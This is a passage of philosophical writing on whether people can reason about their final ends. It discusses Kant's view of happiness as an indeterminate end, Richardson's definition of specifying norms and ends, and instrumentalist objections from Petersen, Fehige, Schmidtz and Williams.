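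The four examples also prove less than Kant wants. They show that getting a thing can have unforeseen bad effects, but that can be true even when the end is definite. A gambler who wants to win a million pounds has a definite end, though he doesn't know which horse to back and any bet may turn out badly. Only the remark about insight goes further, because gaining insight changes what the person wants.

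### What would omniscience settle?

Kant says that nobody can determine with certainty what will make them truly happy because that would require omniscience. If this is the only obstacle, happiness is an unknown end rather than a vague one, and Kant's view gives specificationists little support.

Pinheiro Walla (2015), in *Local Desire Satisfaction and Longterm Wellbeing*, attributes the indeterminacy of happiness to two limits of finite minds. We cannot foresee all the consequences of achieving an end, and we do not know our own desires with certainty. We can find out what we want only through the pleasure or displeasure we feel at the thought of it, and Kant holds that such feelings give us no knowledge of the object, or even of our own condition.

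An omniscient person would clearly know the consequences of their choices. They would also know their own desires, if those desires exist, but like the family looking for a home, they may not have a settled preference.

Suppose that a young doctor can join a ship's crew or take over a village practice, and an omniscient adviser tells her exactly how each life would go. At sea, she would come to love having no neighbours. In the village, she would come to love knowing three generations of the same family. Either way, she would be glad of her choice and relieved to have avoided the other life, so asking which choice she would be glad of does not help her decide. Even with all the facts about both lives, she must still work out which sort of satisfaction she wants.

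A hedonist would reply that the adviser has withheld one fact, namely which life contains more pleasure. Kant could give this reply himself if Pinheiro Walla is right that he is a hedonist about everything except moral motivation. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he writes that a person acting from self-love asks whether to expect satisfaction, "and how much". If amounts of pleasure can be added up over a life, one life has the largest total, or several tie for it, and an omniscient adviser would know which. Other scholars deny that Kant was a hedonist in this sense, and a specificationist who wants him as an ally has good reason to hope that they are right.

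Kant's wording leaves it unclear whether the problem is only ignorance. His appeal to omniscience suggests that there is an answer we cannot reach, as does his statement that prudence would work like skill if one could specify the means to happiness with certainty. But he complains that a person cannot say what he really wants in a way that is "harmonious with himself", which sounds like inconsistency. He also says that the pursuit of happiness greatly thwarts some of the inclinations whose satisfaction is supposed to make it up. An omniscient person with conflicting inclinations would know exactly how they conflict, but might still not know which should give way.

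In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues fairly fully that we don't know what would make us happy, but he only begins to argue that happiness is a vague end. Better information, whether from a doctor, an economist or a very capable AI system, could turn prudence into skill only to the extent that ignorance is the problem.

### The gout sufferer

Earlier in the same book, Kant describes a man with gout who chooses "to enjoy what tastes good and to suffer what he must". Gout is a painful joint inflammation that rich food and alcohol can trigger. The man has no definite and reliable idea of happiness as a whole, but he knows what pleasure a meal will give him and when. Kant is not surprised that one definite inclination can outweigh "a wavering idea". The man reckons that he has at least not given up present enjoyment for a happiness that health may never bring.

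Kant gives no numbers, but some invented ones help separate the two kinds of indeterminacy. Suppose tonight's dinner is worth a certain 10 to the man, after subtracting the pain it will cause tomorrow. If he abstains, he gives up the dinner and has a probability *p* of regaining his health, which would be worth 40. If abstaining fails, he gets nothing. Abstaining is then worth 40 × *p* on average, which equals the value of the dinner when *p* is 1/4. If *p* is 0.15, abstaining is worth 6 and he should eat, but if *p* is 0.5, it is worth 20 and he should abstain.

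If the man lacks only the probability, he should see a doctor, who can replace his guess with a good estimate. He can then work out the rest by multiplication. That makes his problem one of skill under uncertainty, even if the medical question is hard.

But the value of health may also be unsettled. Suppose the man holds two views of a happy life and can give reasons for each. On some mornings he finds it convincing that nothing matters more than long walks and a clear head, which makes health worth 60. By evening he finds it convincing that the best thing in life is drinking with friends, and health without that is worth only 8. If health is worth *V*, the break-even probability is 10/*V*.

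| Worth of health to the man | Break-even probability | What he should do if abstaining has a 50% chance of restoring his health |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/6 | Abstain (30 against 10) |
| 40 | 1/4 | Abstain (20 against 10) |
| 20 | 1/2 | Either (10 against 10) |
| 8 | None, since it would have to exceed 1 | Eat (4 against 10) |

A forecast can still settle some cases. If the doctor puts his chances below 1/6, all of these valuations favour eating. But no forecast could make all of them favour abstaining. Even if abstaining were certain to restore his health, on his evening view he would be giving up 10 to get 8. Better medicine can change *p*, but it would not resolve the disagreement between his morning and evening views, which is about *V*.

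A decision theorist might suggest treating *V* like any other uncertain quantity. If 8 and 60 are equally likely, the average is 34, and the break-even probability is 10/34, or about 0.29. This makes sense if health has a definite worth to the man that he has not yet found out. If he has not settled what he wants from the rest of his life, it is less clear what the probabilities of one half refer to. They might be the chances that he will settle on 8 or 60 after thinking it over, but predicting his decision gives him little help in making it.

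### Is he irrational?

The philosopher Allen Wood thinks that the man with gout has failed at prudence. In Wood's version of the example, which Pinheiro Walla quotes, the man likes brandy and has a liquor cabinet. He knows how to open the cabinet and that leaving it shut will keep the gout away, so he does not lack knowledge of means. He fails to give his satisfaction with life as a whole priority over a momentary impulse. Wood concludes that prudence is a distinct form of practical reason, and that Kant is wrong to describe it as a search for means to happiness.

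Wood's principle of prudence has two parts. People should use reason, understanding and imagination to form a more determinate idea of the greatest total satisfaction they can attain, and they should put happiness, so understood, ahead of all their other non-moral ends. The first part is an instruction to specify happiness, in Wiggins's sense. It makes specification a requirement of reason, which goes beyond anything Kant says in the *Groundwork*. Its only standard for judging one idea of total satisfaction better than another is that the satisfaction be attainable.

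Pinheiro Walla replies that Kant never accuses the man of irrationality. To regain his health, the man would have to change most of his habits, and even then his life might never be very pleasant again. He will suffer some pain whatever he does. If expected pleasure is what counts, he can reasonably choose the dinner. The meal may disappoint and the heartburn may outweigh the brandy, but he can foresee the results of dinner more clearly. On this reading, long-term well-being has no special authority for prudence. It matters to people because they usually expect more pleasure from it, and when they don't, a counsel of prudence gives them no reason to pursue it.

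Kant still thinks that the man should look after his health. If the general inclination to happiness does not determine what he does, "there still remains a law" that he should promote his happiness from duty. His conduct has real moral worth only when he acts from that duty. Pinheiro Walla takes this as evidence that the man's fault is moral. By giving in to momentary pleasures, he treats himself in a way incompatible with his dignity, which violates a duty to himself even if his calculation was sound.

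The text supports Pinheiro Walla on the narrow question, though not conclusively. Kant could find the man's choice unsurprising without thinking it reasonable, since people often make foolish choices that surprise no one. But he presents the man as reckoning, not just giving in. Wood's verdict also assumes that the brandy will leave the man much unhappier later, whereas Kant says in the passage that the man's expectations of health may be groundless.

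To some extent, Wood and Pinheiro Walla are describing different patients. Wood's patient has a good chance of recovery and would value it highly. Pinheiro Walla's patient either has a low chance of recovery or would value it little, and having dinner gives him the best chance of happiness. Wood could accept that this second patient is giving priority to his happiness. The two still disagree about someone who has stopped caring how the rest of his life goes. Wood would call him imprudent, while Pinheiro Walla holds that prudence no longer applies to him and only morality does.

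Neither reading determines whether the man should value health at 8 or at 60. Watson (1983) argues in *Kant on Happiness in the Moral Life* that, for Kant, prudence alone gives no definite principle for organising one's ends, and that uniting them into a rational system requires the moral point of view. That point of view would give the man with gout some guidance if he has a duty to preserve his health, but it would help the teacher much less, since morality presumably permits both Naples and Palermo.

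### Kant's later division of prudence

Kant later thought that part of his classification was mistaken. In the *Groundwork* he had called imperatives of skill "problematic" because the ends they serve are merely possible. In a first introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which he left unpublished, he wrote that this expression contains a contradiction and that he should have called them "technical". Bacin (2019), in *The Error in the Groundwork*, finds the contradiction hard to see. The new label by itself also changes little, since, as Bacin points out, Kant had already used the word "technical" in 1785.

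The same footnote contains Kant's clearest statement about vague ends. He explains that prudence still deserves its own name because its task includes "the determination of that which constitutes this end itself", whereas skill takes its end as known. In a student's notes of his ethics lectures, prudence likewise first determines the end and then finds the means to it. This brings Kant fairly close to Wiggins, since a person who wants to be happy has to settle what happiness consists in, and Kant counts this as part of prudence.

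Kant dropped this contrast in the introduction he published. There, skill and prudence both consist of "technically practical" rules, which he counts as corollaries of theoretical knowledge, and even the general doctrine of happiness contains only rules of skill. According to Bacin, this is because Kant had by then split prudence in two. Finding the means became a kind of skill, and determining the end became a matter of the person's maxims, the general principles on which someone resolves to act. On this account, people ordinarily solve for themselves the problem that Kant had called completely insoluble, though no one's solution is valid for anyone else. Kant increasingly used "prudence" to mean skill in dealing with other people. In his *Anthropology*, he says that people normally reach skill at about twenty and prudence, in this sense, at forty.

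If Bacin is right, the later Kant looks rather like an instrumentalist about happiness. A person adopts a conception of happiness, then uses causal knowledge to find the means to it. Whether Kant really is an instrumentalist depends largely on whether people can adopt a maxim for good or bad non-moral reasons. Bacin describes adopting a maxim as intending something on the basis of one's own desires, which doesn't settle whether they can.

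Nelson (2004), in *Moral and Political Prudence in Kant*, argues that Kant's writings on politics and education contain a richer notion of prudence, which also includes judging what suits a particular situation and learning to adjust one's purposes to those of other citizens. This is closer to Wiggins's situational appreciation than to the calculation of means. Bacin objects that dividing prudence into two meanings obscures how closely determining the end and finding the means are connected. Nelson's evidence mostly concerns how citizens and politicians should apply principles of right, and has less bearing on how the man with gout should decide what he wants.

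### Whose idea of happiness counts?

Kant thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness but no direct duty to promote our own, since duty is a constraint and everybody wants to be happy anyway. But if people cannot say definitely what would make them happy, someone trying to help may be tempted to decide for them.

Kant says in the *Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that when we help other people, they should decide what counts as part of their happiness. When he discusses how much of our own welfare we should give up for others, he adds that each person must determine their true wants by their own feelings. His account of happiness gives him a good reason to say this, because the helper is also a finite being and knows no better than they do what would maximize anyone's well-being. And if part of the question of what someone's happiness consists in is open until that person settles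 it, the helper can't discover the answer to that part beforehand.

Despite this duty, a helper may refuse to provide something that others count as part of their happiness if the helper disagrees and they have no right to it. If the man with gout asks a friend to bring a bottle of brandy, the friend may refuse. But Kant's permission does not extend to deciding for the man that his happiness consists in sobriety and rearranging his life to match.

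Kant is not fully consistent on this point. In the same work, he speaks of the "bitter merit" of promoting other people's true welfare when they do not recognise it, which implies that a helper can sometimes see what is good for someone better than that person can. Pinheiro Walla also cites his remark, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, that human beings agree completely about their genuine natural needs. These passages are easiest to reconcile with the rest if true welfare covers basic needs such as food and health, since a helper can be right about these when the other person is wrong. The friend could then be right that the man needs his health, but the man would still have to decide how large a part health should play in a happy life.

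## How does Richardson say an end is specified?

Wiggins describes deliberation as a search for the best specification, but he does not say exactly what makes one end a specification of another. Henry Richardson offered a definition in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), then made it part of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), a general defence of reasoning about ends. The paper is mostly about norms, which are rules about what people should, must not or may do. The book applies the same idea to ends. Norms and ends overlap a good deal, since a person can treat "help your friends' careers" as a duty, as something to aim at, or as both.

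In the book's *Introduction*, Richardson starts with the decision whether to have children. Many couples accept children as a natural part of marriage, but some deliberate. A professional who worries about pollution may stop at one child, and a poor woman disgusted by the injustice of the world may refuse to have any. Both are asking what place parenthood should have among the other things they care about, rather than looking for a means to it.

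### Why not deduce the answer, or weigh it?

Suppose a woman manages a bookshop where her friend once worked for eleven months. He knew the stock better than anyone and was often late. Now he is applying to run a larger shop, and he asks her for a reference saying he stayed for two years. She thinks that people should help their friends' careers, and also that they should write truthful references.

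She could try to deduce a verdict from a rule. If nobody may ever write anything false in a reference, and "two years" is false, it follows that she may not write it. But if she must also do whatever would help a friend's career, it follows just as validly that she must write it. Deduction can establish what each rule implies, but it can't resolve a conflict between those implications.

Richardson thinks the trouble starts with reading the rules as strictly universal. In *Specifying ends*, the book's fourth chapter, he calls a norm "absolute" if it holds for every possible act of the kind it mentions, as the first premise of a syllogism must. The ends and norms people begin with need not be absolute. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning*, he gives the example "one should normally help those in dire need", which is general because it names no particular person,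 but does not cover every case. Such principles can't support a watertight deduction, but people reason with them all the time.

Specification depends on this looseness. If the manager were strictly bound to do everything that would help a friend's career, adopting the narrower norm "help friends in ways that do not misstate their record" would be no use, because the old rule would still require her to write "two years". She could avoid that only by rejecting the old rule as false. If she holds instead that friends should generally help each other's careers, she can keep that view while she works out which help it calls for.

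She could also weigh the two norms against each other. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. Each duty always counts for or against an act, even when another duty overrides it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should miss the meeting to prevent a serious accident. Ross saw no general rules for estimating which duty is stronger in a given case, so he left that to judgement.

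Richardson does not deny that people can do this. He says that the trouble with intuitive balancing is "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" (quoted in Furlan 2024, *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he adds that nobody decides to prevent the accident by first discovering that this duty is the stronger one. Calling it stronger only restates the conclusion. If a colleague asks the manager why she refused to write "two years" and she answers that honesty weighed more, the colleague learns nothing new.

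*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), a defence of weighing in medical ethics, replies that people can give reasons for the weights. Suppose parents refuse, on religious grounds, a safe treatment without which their child will die. The harm is extreme and the burden of treatment slight, so the parents' authority should give way, though it might not if the benefit were smaller. This is a fair reply, and Richardson himself accepts weighing where a principle calls for it, as when a surgeon who must avoid net harm compares the pain of an operation with the good it will do. But once the reasons are explicit, they can be written into the norm, which becomes "respect parents' refusals unless the treatment is safe and the child would die without it". *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* concedes that the outcome of weighing may resemble a specification. A worry remains that a tidy rule hides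 what was given up. Somebody who reads "help friends in ways that do not misstate their record" will not learn from it that a friend may have lost a job.

### The definition

On the 1990 definition, one norm or end specifies another if it meets four conditions:

1. The two are of the same type. Both are ends, for example, or both are requirements, prohibitions or permissions.
2. Whatever satisfies the "absolute counterpart" of the narrower one also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the broader one.
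3. The narrower one adds substance. It says what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom something is to be done, or how to pursue or conceive the end.
4. Everything it adds is relevant to the original.

Furlan sets out the last three of these conditions but omits the one about type. The absolute counterpart of a norm is the same norm without words like "generally". Richardson needs it because no single act can satisfy or break a norm about what people should generally do. He treats both norms as absolute only while comparing them.

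"Help friends in ways that do not misstate their record" is of the same type as "help your friends' careers", since both require the manager to help. "You may help friends if you do not misstate their record" would fail this condition because it only permits her to help.

It also meets the second condition, which Richardson calls extensional narrowing, because anything that counts as help of this kind also counts as help. An honest reference that praises the friend's knowledge of the stock would help him without misstating anything, and so would an evening spent rehearsing his interview. A reference saying "two years" might well get him the job, so it could help him without being help of this kind.

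The added clause has substance because it describes how to help. "Help some of your friends" also covers less than "help your friends", but it changes only the quantity, which Richardson does not count as specification. The manager could learn that she need help only some of her friends and still not know what to write. Richardson also says that merely making an exception is not enough. Exceptions are harder to distinguish from specifications, since "help friends, except by misstating their record" rules out exactly the same references as the added clause. The difference seems to be whether the clause clarifies what help the norm required all along or only removes part of that requirement.

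Finally, the clause is relevant. Writing references is one of the main ways people help their friends' careers, and a friend who gets a job through a false record may lose it as soon as the new employer calls the old one.

"Help friends on Tuesdays" meets the first three conditions. It requires the manager to help, help on a Tuesday is help, and the clause specifies when. It fails the fourth because the day of the week has nothing to do with friendship or careers. If the friend ran a market stall that opened only on Tuesdays, the clause would be relevant. The definition includes no test of relevance, so somebody has to judge relevance from the circumstances.

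"Let friends fend for themselves" fails the second condition, because leaving the friend to find a job alone is a different end, not in itself a way of helping him. The manager might reply that he needs to learn to cope without her, as people sometimes do. Her norm would then be something like "help friends by leaving them to do what they need to learn", which requires her to notice whether he is learning.

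Even experts can fail to meet the second condition. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made specification popular in medical ethics, offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which people state how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Richardson objected that connecting the two norms requires a complex argument. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* explains that a patient may change their mind but fall into a coma before changing the document, in which case a doctor who follows it does not respect the patient's autonomy. "Respect autonomy by following advance directives" fixes the wording but leaves the doctor to judge when following the document would respect the patient.

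The four conditions don't determine which norm the manager should narrow. She could keep "help your friends' careers" and narrow the other norm to "write truthful references for jobs in which a bad appointment could hurt someone". This is still a norm about writing truthful references, and the added clause limits which references it covers and is relevant to why references should be true. A bad appointment at a bookshop is unlikely to hurt anyone, so she could write "two years". Furlan reports the objection that specification relies on an earlier decision about which principle matters more, and here it seems to. The definition distinguishes specifications from other changes of mind, but both good and bad specifications can meet it.

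### What is left for deduction?

Richardson expects that once people have specified their norms well enough for a situation, they will often see what to do by "simple inspection". The manager's last step could then be a deduction: the reference must not misstate his record, "two years" would misstate it, so she must not write "two years". Paulo argues in *Specifying Specification* (2016) that specification itself, once spelled out, looks much like deduction as legal theorists understand it.

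The comparison is useful, but it does not make the earlier step a matter of logic. A by-law that bans vehicles from a park implies nothing about bicycles until someone decides whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle for this purpose. Lawyers may treat that decision as part of the deduction, but it does not follow from the by-law alone. Similarly, "generally help your friends' careers" does not imply "help them without misstating their record".

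Specified norms also leave some cases unclear. If the manager says nothing about her friend's lateness, for example, it is unclear whether she has misstated his record. Furlan draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules always leave some cases open because language does, and suggests that specification may belong to a misguided effort to write rules that need no judgement. This would be a serious objection to anyone who hoped to write norms that settle every case. Richardson doesn't need such norms, because his specified norms are not absolute either, and the manager can specify hers again when the question of lateness comes up.

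### Richardson's case of the newborn

One case in the 1990 paper concerns a severely malformed newborn whose parents ask the doctors to withhold food and water. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* describes three norms that conflict in this case. One forbids deliberate killing, another directs doctors to respect parents' reasonable choices, and the third directs medical staff to benefit their patients.

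Richardson has the mother specify the norm against killing, as a way of respecting her child. Her specified norm is that it is generally wrong to directly kill innocent human beings who have attained self-consciousness, or who could develop it and would not be better off dead, but that it is not generally wrong to kill human beings who fit neither description. Richardson also specifies the norm about parents, so that doctors should respect parents' reasonable choices "so long as they respect the children's rights".

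These norms give the doctors more definite questions to answer. Could this child ever become self-conscious? If so, would the child be better off dead? Would granting the request violate one of the child's rights? If the child could never become self-conscious, the mother's version of the first norm no longer rules out granting the request.

The philosopher Carson Strong thinks that this approach soon stops providing answers. He describes an infant with trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, serious heart defects and a gullet that does not reach the stomach. The infant has a 10% chance of surviving the first year, and then only with severe mental deficits. Surgery could correct the gullet, but it is unclear whether the infant has a right to it, so the norm about parents does not settle the matter. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* also criticizes Richardson for giving almost no reasons for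 the criterion of self-consciousness. The criticism is justified, because a norm that withdraws protection from some newborns needs an argument, and meeting four conditions does not provide one.

The case also raises a difficulty about the second condition. Suppose the doctors withhold food from a newborn who fits neither of the mother's descriptions. They comply with her norm but not with "never kill", so in this sense some acts satisfy the narrower norm without satisfying the broader one. The condition holds only if we compare the acts that each norm forbids, since "never kill" forbids every killing that the mother's norm forbids. Richardson probably means it this way, but the awkward result is that making a prohibition more definite permits acts that were previously forbidden, whereas making an end more definite leaves fewer outcomes that achieve it. Critics who suspect that specification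 is a way of finding loopholes therefore have a better case against it for prohibitions than for ends.

### The obstacles to reasoning about ends

The book tries to remove three philosophical obstacles, which Richardson calls "scope", "system" and "source". In a review for the journal *Informal Logic*, the philosopher Eugene Garver adds that the last part addresses a fourth, deliberation among people who deeply disagree. Richardson later wrote another book about how public agencies reason about ends.

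The scope obstacle is the thought that we deliberate from ends, so we cannot deliberate about them. One version appeals to the meaning of "deliberate", as the traditional reading of Aristotle does. Richardson answers that an end can frame a problem and still be open to revision. But he admits in *Specifying ends* that an opponent may call this "a purely verbal victory", because it does not follow that anyone can revise an end rationally.

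The more serious version comes from a view that Richardson calls pseudo-Humean. If people have reason to do only what connects with their motives, and reasoning cannot create a motive, then reasoning seems unable to give anyone an end. Richardson cannot simply dismiss this objection, since he accepts a broad form of the view that reasons depend on motives. But he can use his definition to reply. The manager already cares about her friend's career. When she decides to help him honestly, reasoning does not have to create a new motive, because honest help is a version of what she already wanted.

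The system obstacle arises because people have many conflicting ends. To choose between them rationally, it seems, a person must hold some end fixed as the criterion. The person then cannot deliberate about that end, or reason about anything that cannot be measured by it.

Even someone who overcomes both obstacles may think that we cannot reason about an ultimate end such as happiness. The source obstacle is that if every other end gets its point from the ultimate end, we have nothing further to test the ultimate end against.

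Richardson's answer depends on his account of final ends. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defined ultimate ends as those people value solely for their own sake. *Ends in deliberation*, the book's third chapter, treats finality as a matter of degree. Some ends are more final than others because people recognise them as regulating or overriding other ends, at least in certain contexts. A father who takes an evening job for the sake of his children will turn down one that keeps him away at every bedtime, because the end he works for also limits which jobs he will accept. Ends can form a hierarchy of this kind even if no single end is at the top.

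An end can regulate other ends without being the source of their value. Garver compares Richardson's view with a remark by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor holds that a good life is good partly because contemplation belongs to it, and denies that contemplation is good because it belongs to such a life. If this is right, people can learn about an ultimate end from its constituents. For example, a woman takes up gardening to get through a wet spring, and ten years later it is part of what makes her life good. She has revised her idea of a good life without appealing to a higher end.

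Richardson calls the obstacles "philosophical inventions", and Garver suspects that they also had practical uses. On his account, Mill and Sidgwick made rational choice depend on a common measure partly to protect people from having to defend their ends in public. Some people may also prefer not to argue about an end, because if they rely on arguments to support it, they may later find arguments against it. These are reasons not to question ends, or at least other people's ends, but they do not show that nobody can reason about them.

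### Deliberating without an umpire

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that there must be one ultimate principle to act as "umpire" when others conflict. He thought it was the principle of utility, which tells people to promote happiness. Henry Sidgwick stated the assumption behind this argument, which is that reason can settle a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is both more general and more firmly warranted than either. In the bookshop, the third might be "do whatever produces the most happiness overall". The manager would estimate how much happiness each reference would produce and write the one that would produce more.

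This rests on the idea that a rational choice needs a common measure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Richardson says that two options are deliberatively commensurable if, before the person chooses, a single dimension of value can adequately represent everything that bears on the choice. He notes that Kant also thought rational choice required commensurability, but only within prudence.

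Richardson objects that Sidgwick ties a judgement's authority to its generality, although the two can vary independently. In a passage that Garver quotes, he writes that "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest". The manager may well be more certain that she should not write "two years" than of any theory about total happiness. If such a theory implied that she should write it, she would have a reason to doubt the theory.

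If more general norms need not have more authority, people do not have to settle every conflict by appealing to a more general norm. Richardson follows the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that we can revise either a particular judgement or a principle to make the two fit. In *Practical coherence* (1994), the book's seventh chapter, Richardson argues that when a step from a norm to a conclusion is not deductive, other norms can support it. The aim, as he had put it in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, is to specify each end so that it fits best with all the others.

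The manager has several other ends to consider. She wants her friend to get a job he can keep. She wants other booksellers to go on believing her references, including any she later writes for him. And she wants the two of them to be able to talk about the job afterwards without her having to remember what she said. All of these support helping him honestly, and none has to rank above the rest. So she writes a page about how well he knew the stock, gives the correct dates, and offers to speak to the owner of the larger shop. She now has a better idea of what being a good friend to him involves, and it no longer conflicts with telling the truth. She got there without concluding that truthfulness outweighs friendship. This will not always work. If only a false reference could get him the job, he would lose something she wanted him to have.

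Richardson answers the worry that coherence has become the umpire by saying that people can also re-specify what they mean by coherence, so the deliberator keeps what he calls "reflective sovereignty". He writes that no particular kind of consideration has to end the argument, and that the "sovereign deliberator" "declares closure". This avoids an umpire, but a person with so much authority over both the ends and the standard may be hard to prove wrong, which raises a serious question about whether coherence is an adequate standard at all.

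For Richardson, one end may regulate another only in some contexts, so a more final end doesn't have to settle every conflict, as Mill's principle does. Honesty limits how the manager helps her friend, but on another occasion friendship may limit what she is willing to tell a stranger about him, even if all of it is true.

### Specifying an end and abandoning it

Garver gives two examples of how an end can change in deliberation. One person starts by wanting national security and comes to value acting courageously, which Garver describes as limiting an end to what one can achieve oneself. Another wants to be a doctor, but law school looks better to her the more she learns about medicine. Garver describes this as dropping an end for one that now seems better.

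Richardson's second condition explains the verdict on the second example. Running a village practice or working in a hospital would satisfy the end of being a doctor, so either could specify it. Practising law would not satisfy it, so the would-be doctor who turns to law has abandoned her end, though perhaps for excellent reasons. Richardson does not think specifying is the only rational way to revise a commitment. He says people can also make a commitment more abstract.

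However, whether she has specified her original end or given it up depends on how we describe that end. Suppose she wanted to be a doctor in order to help people in trouble. Defending tenants against eviction is a way of doing that. It is then true both that she has given up medicine and that she has specified the broader end that attracted her to it.

The condition is harder to apply where people disagree about what the original end included, as they did over whether a simplified Aramis would still be Aramis. We can use the definition to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right, because to apply it we must already know what would satisfy the original end. With a vague end, we know this only for the clear cases.

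Furlan thinks specification faces a deeper problem, because Richardson wants it both to respect the original norm and to change its content, and Furlan doubts it can do both. For ends, the two requirements seem compatible. The teacher who settles on Galicia has changed her aim, since Naples would no longer satisfy it, but she has kept her original end, since ten days in the village would still be an interesting holiday. The objection is stronger against the mother's norm about killing, which permits some killings that the original, taken strictly, forbade. A doctor who accepted the original could reasonably say that the mother has replaced it.

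## Is specification only means-end reasoning under another name?

The teacher who settles on Galicia keeps the end she started with. An instrumentalist can therefore accept her whole story and still deny that she reasoned about an end. On this view, she wanted an interesting holiday and found a good way to have one. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues against instrumentalism but explains why people find it natural. When someone asks why you should do something, it is hard to see what you could answer except that it serves something you already want.

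### Can anyone revise an end for a reason?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. Suppose a woman changes one of her final ends. If she has a reason, she must have judged that the end fell short of some standard, and that standard then seems to have been her real end all along. If she has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Either way, she has not revised a final end by reasoning. Petersen takes this to be the thought behind Hume's view of reason.

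Petersen's example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, who comes to value good cheer over money. Most readers think his new end is better than his old one. An instrumentalist can say that Scrooge wanted happiness throughout and discovered that money was a poor means to it. Petersen replies that such a vague goal is unhelpful. On Christmas Eve, Scrooge could have sincerely said that happiness consisted in counting his money. He wanted happiness both before and after he changed, so wanting it does not alone explain the change.

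Specificationists answer the dilemma by denying that whatever guides a revision must be a further end. As Petersen presents their reply, the standard that guides revision is coherence, which is too formal to be a goal. Similarly, a woman correcting a letter to her aunt follows the rules of grammar, but she is not writing in order to be grammatical.

Instrumentalists need standards of this kind too. Someone who wants tea has a reason to boil water. If the principle "take the means to your ends" could guide her only if she also wanted to follow it, she would need a further reason to take the means to that end, and so on without limit. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, one of the fullest recent defences of the view, also relies on such a standard, holding that people should revise their desires when doing so would bring them more desire fulfilment. On this account, a man in love with someone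 who will never love him back has a reason to get over it. That reason can rest simply on the fact that he cannot satisfy his desire, and he need not also want desire fulfilment as such. If this standard can guide revision without being one of his ends, the dilemma gives no reason to think that coherence cannot.

The other half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. She chooses surgery as a means to having one, and years later she practises it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end "maieutic", after the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. If Kate had operated only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But her teenage wish to settle on something disappeared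 when she settled, and her reasons for operating remained. So a further end can give a person reason to adopt a new end without being her real end from then on.

Schmidtz adds that choices like Kate's serve a broader end, having something to live for, and that we can compare ends by how well they would serve it. Kate also loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will probably never give her a sense of competence. A man who wants to be high on drugs for its own sake would lose much of his ability to care about anything else. Schmidtz presents all this as ordinary means-end reasoning, and he claims only that it can make the choice of an end rational, not the end itself. But he admits that the wish for something to live for is at first too vague to rank the alternatives. Until Kate has some idea of what would count as something to live for, she cannot tell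 whether surgery would provide it. Schmidtz's method therefore seems to depend on specification, at least early on.

### Are constituents means?

An instrumentalist could also broaden the word "means" to cover anything that contributes to an end. Wiggins distinguishes causal means from constituents, but a constituent contributes to the end too. On this definition, the trip to Galicia is a means to an interesting holiday, and the search for a specification is a search for means.

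Bernard Williams agrees with Hume about a great deal, but he denies that practical reasoning is only a search for causal means. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1980) argues that people's reasons depend on their "subjective motivational set", which includes their loyalties, projects and ways of valuing things as well as their desires. Reasoning from this set can also involve ordering several things so that they all fit in, deciding which of two irreconcilable things matters more, or finding "constitutive solutions", such as deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. Williams cites Wiggins and Kolnai here. Deliberation can also change the set itself, since someone who imagines more concretely what a thing would be like may start or stop wanting it.

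Williams does require that deliberation start from something the person already cares about. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no deliberation could lead him from his actual motivations to joining up, Williams thinks that calling him irrational is "bluff". But suppose that Owen had wanted to be a credit to his family and had never considered what that would take. He might have concluded that it took the courage to refuse. He would then have specified an end he already had, which meets Williams's requirement.

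Specificationists can therefore accept Williams's limit, though not every philosopher does. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines several newer arguments for the limit and finds none sufficient. That debate is about whether someone can have a reason to do something that nothing in their motivations supports, but the teacher and the bookshop manager both start with a relevant motive.

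Schmidtz gives an example that bears on whether finding a constituent of an end is finding a means to it. A man wants some aerobic exercise and could either run two miles or ride a stationary bicycle. The run would be a constituent of getting exercise. The man compares the two by asking which is easier on his knees, which takes less time and whether the bicycle would wake the neighbours. Schmidtz points out that none of this is deliberation about whether to exercise, and concludes that people do not assess a final end just by deliberating about its constituents.

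This seems right about the run. The man knows from the start that both activities count as exercise, and he uses his other ends to choose between them, so it is natural enough to say that he is choosing a means. The teacher's reasoning, unlike the man's, has changed what would count as success. Once she realises that she wants company, a fortnight by herself would count as a failure.

An instrumentalist may still call both of these "finding means", but that gives up part of instrumentalism's appeal, which was that we can test a means against its end. If finding a means can include settling what would count as achieving the end, there is no finished end to test it against. The instrumentalist would then have to explain how people can do this kind of "means-end reasoning" well or badly, just as specificationists have to explain how people can reason well or badly about ends. Hardly anyone disputes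 the importance of means-end reasoning in the narrow sense. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that many philosophers reject instrumentalism, but that many also take coordinating means and ends to be part of what rationality is.

### Finding out what one already wanted

Fehige's own defence depends heavily on what he counts as an end, not on how we use the word "means". On his account, roughly, a person wants something if it would please her to represent it fully to herself, which requires having it vividly in mind and understanding what it is. A plumber mending a tap still wants his children to be happy even though he is not thinking about them, because the thought would please him if he turned to it. Fehige suggests we might refine this test by asking how the person would feel when calm, sober and awake, and whether she would be happier picturing the thing or its absence.

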